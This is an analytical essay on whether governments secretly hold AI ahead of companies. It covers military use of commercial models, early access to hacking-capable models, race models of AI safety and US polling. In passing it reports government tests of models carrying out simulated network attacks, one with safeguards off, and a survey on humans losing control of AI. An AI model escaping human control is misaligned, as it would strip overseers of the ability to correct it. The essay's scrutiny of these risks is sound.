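The most dramatic possibility is that a government has a **secret general system years ahead** of the companies. In the United States this would require either an enormous hidden stock of chips or a run of algorithmic discoveries that nobody else has made, and the Pentagon's reliance on commercial models is evidence against both. In July 2025 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, told The Washington Times (2025) that it was "still unclear" when AGI might arrive. His statement is only weak evidence against a secret system, since he would be very unlikely to reveal one.

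China is harder to judge from outside. The Washington Times points out that many details of its AI research are hidden, and Ellis admitted that American intelligence had not watched technological targets well enough in the past. DeepSeek surprised its American competitors in 2025 without trying to hide. But a hidden Chinese programme would face a worse shortage of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The secret effort in Shenzhen to copy Western chipmaking machines also suggests that Beijing lacks the chips it wants.

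**Secret specialised systems** are much more likely. A model that picks out submarines in sonar recordings or sorts intercepted radio signals can be small and cheap to train. Suitable training data is scarce, but intelligence agencies have recordings and images that no company can buy. There may also be no competing commercial product. Ellis said that the CIA had "in-house capabilities", though he did not describe them. Both countries almost certainly have systems that outperform anything public at some narrow task, but outsiders have no good way to tell by how much.

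The United States is publicly known to use **commercial models on classified networks**. Claude is used in classified systems, and Ellis said the CIA was "bringing models onto the high side", meaning its secret networks. Such a system can be more useful than the public version, even if the underlying model is the same, because it has secret documents and tools to work with. The evidence for China is less direct. DeepSeek has published the weights of its models, so the Chinese armed forces can copy them onto a closed network without permission, and they very likely have.

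**Early or exclusive access** to company models has become much more important in 2026. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, from the general public and gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in their software first. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested it. A later version completed one simulated attack on a computer network in six of ten attempts, and another, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first attack in three of ten attempts, so Anthropic was ahead of its closest rival, but not by a huge margin.

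The AI blogger thezvi wrote in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* that by May the US Commerce Department was deciding who else could use Mythos and was fighting the intelligence agencies over who should be in charge. Germany had asked for access, and thezvi believed, though not confidently, that Washington was blocking this against Anthropic's wishes. He also wrote that the model had surprised the US government, partly because the government's testing centre had so little money. This surprise is hard to reconcile with the idea that officials already had something better, although the officials who were surprised may not have been the ones who would know.

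OpenAI divided access to GPT-6 Astra in a similar way in September 2026. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the AI Security Institute had already tried a version with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. At least one government has therefore used a more dangerous version of a leading model than the public can, even if only to test it.

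These leads last for weeks or months. The voluntary American review gives officials a head start of at most 30 days. A few weeks could still matter a great deal to an agency that wanted to find flaws in foreign computer systems before their owners fixed them. The companies have the longest access because they use their models internally before anyone else sees them.

The ratings below are judgements from this evidence, not calculated probabilities.

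| Claim | United States | China | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret general system years ahead | Very unlikely | Very unlikely, but with less confidence | Leading researchers disappearing in large numbers, millions of chips missing from sales records, or an unexplained site using several gigawatts |
| Secret specialised systems ahead of public ones | Almost certain for some tasks | Almost certain for some tasks | Declassified tests in which ordinary commercial models did just as well |
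| Commercial models on classified networks | Established | Very likely | For China, purchase records or leaked documents showing which models its forces use |
| Early or exclusive access to company models | Established for civilian officials, likely for intelligence agencies | Likely, given the party's power over companies | Access lists showing that armed forces had a model many months early, or that companies had kept them out |

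## Reassurance and alarm about secret military technology

A secret general AI system years ahead of those built by AI companies is very unlikely, but some people believe that a military has one. Some of them are reassured because they think such AI has existed for years without a disaster. Others think a hidden system would be more dangerous than a public one. Anyone can examine the premises behind both reactions without knowing whether such a system exists.

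### The case for reassurance

The argument from survival has three premises:

1. A military has had advanced AI for years.
2. If AI of this kind were likely to cause a catastrophe, it would have done so by now.
3. There has been no catastrophe.

If all three were true, people would have less to fear from the companies' models as they caught up. But the second premise fails if the system is new, unused or still improving. In June 1945, someone who knew about the Manhattan Project could have pointed out that it had run for three years without a disaster, but nobody had finished a bomb yet.

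Even years of heavy use are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a system is safe or that it has a 5 per cent chance of causing a visible disaster each year. After five quiet years, the probability that it is the dangerous kind has fallen from 50 per cent to:

(0.5 × 0.95⁵) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95⁵ + 0.5) ≈ 44 per cent

If the yearly risk of a catastrophe were 50 per cent, the chance of getting through five years without one would be about 3 per cent. Five years without a catastrophe are therefore good evidence against a high yearly risk, but not against a small one. A catastrophe that killed everyone would also leave nobody to notice it, though philosophers dispute how much this weakens survival as evidence of safety.

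The third premise could be false without the public knowing. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a secret Soviet weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, use the case to illustrate the dangers of developing such weapons, but misdate it to 1982.

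Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether AI has contributed to deaths in war. Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026) reports that American missiles hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 and killed over 150 people. Much of the US news coverage then focused on whether the military had used Claude to select the school as a target. The article does not establish whether it had.

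People may also feel reassured because armed forces train their staff, restrict access to weapons and punish people who break the rules, whereas AI companies sell their models to millions of strangers. This discipline is a reasonable source of reassurance about unauthorised use, but it does much less to prevent a bad order.

Pete Hegseth told senators in May 2026 that humans, not AI, make lethal decisions. In September, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment testified that the Pentagon had reported striking more than 3,000 targets in the first week of the Iran war, and that the total had reached 13,000 by the ceasefire. That total averages roughly 300 targets a day. The figures don't show how carefully anyone checked each target, but human approval is a weaker safeguard if the people giving it have little time.

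A third source of comfort is the idea that competent people are monitoring the technology. If a military had been running advanced AI for years, its experts would presumably understand the dangers better than anyone and would act in time. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*, describes a survey in which dozens of current and former officials put the risk of people losing control of AI at 10 per cent or more. Nearly half the respondents serve or have served in the Defense Department. The survey is only modest evidence against the idea, because "dozens" doesn't tell us what percentage of officials hold this view, and many of them may never have had access to secret AI work.

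In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) urged senators to make sure national security staff understood what was happening in AI. This was a problem partly because the government was not developing the technology. The US government's reported surprise at Claude Mythos Preview a year later suggests that the problem persisted.

A secret programme would justify reassurance if it had used a comparable system heavily for years, recorded the failures and let independent experts examine the records. Someone who only suspects that a programme exists has no evidence that it has done any of this.

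### The case for alarm

One argument for alarm is that outsiders find faults that insiders miss, so a system that no outsider can test will have more undiscovered faults. A researcher at AT&T, for example, found a simple mistake in the Clipper chip a year after the government announced it. A government could still have a secret system tested independently by giving security clearances to experts from outside the programme, but the public would have to take its word that it had done so.

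Another argument is that people should have some say over a technology that could change their lives, and they can't have that say if they don't know it exists. Legislators can consent on the public's behalf, but only seven or eight of them knew that the hidden money was for the atomic bomb.

The public can also be uninformed about military technology that officials discuss openly. In a survey by the Institute for Global Affairs and YouGov, cited by Mother Jones, only 8 per cent of Americans had heard "a lot" about the military's use of AI in the Iran war, even though Hegseth had been openly promoting an "AI-first" department. This suggests that disclosure, while necessary for consent, may not be enough.

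Secrecy would also make it easier for a few people to misuse a powerful system, which is Forethought's main worry about a single AI project. The danger depends on what the system can do. A secret model for finding submarines would give officials little power over their fellow citizens, but a general system that could replace soldiers, police and civil servants would let its controllers act without the co-operation of people who might refuse.

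The secret systems that almost certainly exist are specialised, so these arguments justify much less alarm about them than about a secret general system, which probably does not exist. A secret targeting or surveillance tool needs independent checks because it could kill or spy on the wrong people, but it will not take over a country.

The remaining argument is that rivals who suspect a secret programme will hurry to match it. Mitre warned senators that a race for AGI could trigger a conflict rather than deter one. Whether suspicion leads to a race depends partly on what governments choose to reveal.

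### When states reveal a secret capability

A government with a secret weapon faces a trade-off. If it reveals the weapon, rivals may find a way to counter it. If it keeps the weapon secret, it gains no political advantage from it in peacetime, because rivals don't know it exists. Most earlier research emphasised the reasons for secrecy. Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states in a long peacetime competition are more likely to reveal a capability when it can potentially be duplicated and when the adversary may not be able to counter it. The first condition presumably matters because a state loses less by exposing something it can replace.

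Some secret military technologies still work after an adversary learns that they exist. The United States could admit in 1988 that it had the F-117 stealth aircraft without making it useless, because knowing about the aircraft does not make it visible on radar. A code-breaking method is easier to counter, because the target can change its cipher as soon as it learns of the method.

States may also want rivals to know only part of the truth. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, points out that a government can reveal just enough to make a competitor spend money defending against a capability it does not fully understand. CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* identifies three reasons states might reveal secret capabilities during a crisis: to substitute for military action, to reduce the risk of brinkmanship, and to make up for weakness on the battlefield. Allison, Herzog and colleagues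 (2020), in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*, debate the danger that the technology will spread.

An AI system that finds flaws in foreign software would probably lose value if revealed, as code-breaking methods do, because the other side could look for the flaws and repair them. A government that had one would have good reason to keep it secret, so silence is poor evidence that a government has no such system. Public boasts are also poor evidence of what a country has. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", when the country had very few.

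### How knowing a rival's progress can raise the risk

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race to develop powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

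A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 minus the level of "enmity", which ranges from 0 to 1. At an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams with an enmity of 1. Team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.3, out of a maximum of 2. If each knows only its own capability, the best strategy in the model is:

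safety = capability ÷ (1 + enmity × number of rivals)

A chooses a safety level of 0.75 and B chooses 0.65. Their scores are also 0.75 and 0.65, so A wins, with a 25 per cent risk of disaster.

Now suppose both teams know both capabilities. B gains nothing if A wins, so it is willing to drop every precaution and score 1.3. To stay level, A has to cut its safety to 0.2, since 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. A still wins, but the risk of disaster is now 80 per cent.

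The same knowledge would make the race safer if B were far behind. With a capability of 0.4, B could score at most 0.4, even without precautions. A could take every precaution and still score 0.5, so the risk would fall from 25 per cent to zero.

The overall effect of information depends on how often the teams are close in skill. The table gives the average risk for two teams, calculated with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues. A higher maximum means skill matters more than cutting corners.

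| Enmity | Maximum capability | Teams know no capabilities, even their own | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Risk is lowest under ignorance in every row. Learning a rival's capability raises the risk in two of the four rows, lowers it in one and makes no difference in the other. These percentages follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts, since nobody has measured the enmity between the United States and China on this scale.

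The model also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager dropped this assumption by adding luck. In their version, A's chance of winning depends on its lead in the score and on a number, m, that measures how decisive a lead is:

chance that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead))

With a lead of 0.2, A's chance of winning is 55 per cent if m is 1, 77 per cent if m is 6, and almost 100 per cent if m is 30. When m is low, cutting corners is a poor choice because it increases the danger and does little to improve the chance of winning.

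Emery-Xu and colleagues found that knowing the rival's capability lowers the average risk unless the race is highly decisive. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, full knowledge is riskier only when decisiveness (m) is above about 6. Below that, close rivals who know each other's capability have less reason to sacrifice safety, while a state that doesn't know its rival's capability still takes risks if it believes its own is low.

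One example comes from the Cold War. In 1957, the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to catch up. The United States learned the truth in 1961, when it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have prevented some of the rush. But the United States had built over 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of the expansion came after officials knew they were ahead, which the model does not explain.

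The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 prompted the United States to race, as the model predicts when rivals are close. Each government already knew that the other had a satellite programme, but President Eisenhower had not treated speed as a priority until the Soviets proved they had succeeded. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons from 1979 without prompting its rivals to race. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so they are not an independent test of it.

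*Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that face a high risk of disaster relative to their profits and would prefer to stop if and only if their rivals did. If they cannot monitor one another properly, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each firm holds out hoping the others will give up first. A treaty that let countries verify a pause could therefore reduce the danger, even if sharing details of their progress would increase it.

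For AI, suspicion that a rival has a secret lead could be more dangerous than proof that it has a large one. A state that only feared it was behind would have a reason to neglect safety and keep racing, but it might give up if it knew it was hopelessly behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is consistent with this, although an idealised experiment is a limited guide to how governments behave.

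### Whom Americans trust with AI

*Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports a June 2018 survey that asked 2,000 American adults how much confidence they had in various organisations to develop AI. Half had "a great deal" or "a fair amount" of confidence in university researchers, 49 per cent in the US military and 44 per cent in technology companies. Each person rated only five of the 15 organisations, so about 670 people rated each one, few enough that even the gap between the military and technology companies could be due to chance.

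While 49 per cent of the public had confidence in the military to develop AI, only 26 per cent had confidence in the federal government to manage it in the public interest, compared with 41 per cent for technology companies. Zhang and Dafoe note that other surveys had found similarly high confidence in the military and low confidence in elected officials, so the 49 per cent probably reflects the reputation of the armed forces more than their skill with AI.

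Polls from 2026 show that many Americans want limits on the military, though they asked different questions and so cannot show how far trust in it has changed. During the February dispute over Claude, a poll of 1,976 adults found that 53 per cent would let AI companies restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while 29 per cent thought companies must give the military full access. According to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 45 per cent also opposed using emergency laws to force companies to comply, against 35 per cent in favour. Almost half supported research on AI-controlled weapons but not their deployment, and only 21 per cent supported deployment. Secretly deploying such weapons would go against the wishes of most of the public.

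Americans do not seem to trust companies much more than the government. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that 52 per cent of voters saw big technology companies as the greater threat to the country's future and 47 per cent chose big government, compared with 35 and 58 per cent in 2019. Yet CBS News found in May 2026 that two-thirds of Americans doubted that government policy would ensure the appropriate use of AI.

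Attitudes also depend on who is in power. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. A person's trust in a secret state programme might also change after an election.

Despite these doubts, many people want the government to have more power over AI companies. In June 2026 the polling firm Verasight (2026) found that 81 per cent of 1,690 adults would let the government block the release of risky systems, and 69 per cent would make AI firms transfer half their stock to a public fund. But only 30 per cent trusted the government more than leading developers to judge whether a model was safe. Supporting regulation and a public share of the profits does not mean wanting the state to build frontier AI itself, still less in secret.

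### How belief changes the demand for rules or a race

People are more willing to support military AI at home when they believe a rival is developing it. In a 2018 survey of adult internet users, Brookings found that 30 per cent thought the United States should develop AI for warfare and 39 per cent did not. When respondents were asked to suppose that adversaries were already doing so, support rose to 45 per cent and opposition fell to 25 per cent.

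Warnings about an arms race may somewhat reduce support for investment in military AI. Zhang and Dafoe gave some respondents a short article about the risk that an AI arms race with China would cause a catastrophic war. It reduced support for more investment in military AI, though they describe the effect as slight in their summary and as 27 per cent in the main text. An article urging the United States to stay ahead of China had no measurable effect, perhaps because people already knew that argument.

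*American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 87 per cent of Americans thought foreign governments were at least somewhat likely to use AI to attack the United States. This fear has not produced overwhelming demand for an AI race. In October 2026, 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

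Voters are more divided over whether the United States should co-ordinate AI regulation with other countries. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) found that 51 per cent wanted it to do so and 49 per cent wanted it to act alone.

None of these polls asked whether people thought their own military had secret AI, so the effect of that belief on their politics can only be inferred. People have less reason to demand new rules if they think competent officials already have the technology under control, and more reason if they think officials are hiding a dangerous system, though they may then doubt that rules would affect a secret programme.

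The evidence offers little reassurance, but the alarm it supports is limited to specialised and commercial systems that armed forces use without enough outside scrutiny. Independent testers with security clearances and better-informed congressional committees would help with those systems and with any more advanced one that appeared. Suspicion of a foreign programme is a good reason to gather intelligence and negotiate ways to verify limits, but not to cut safety work, because the rival may have no lead and may be watching for signs of a race.
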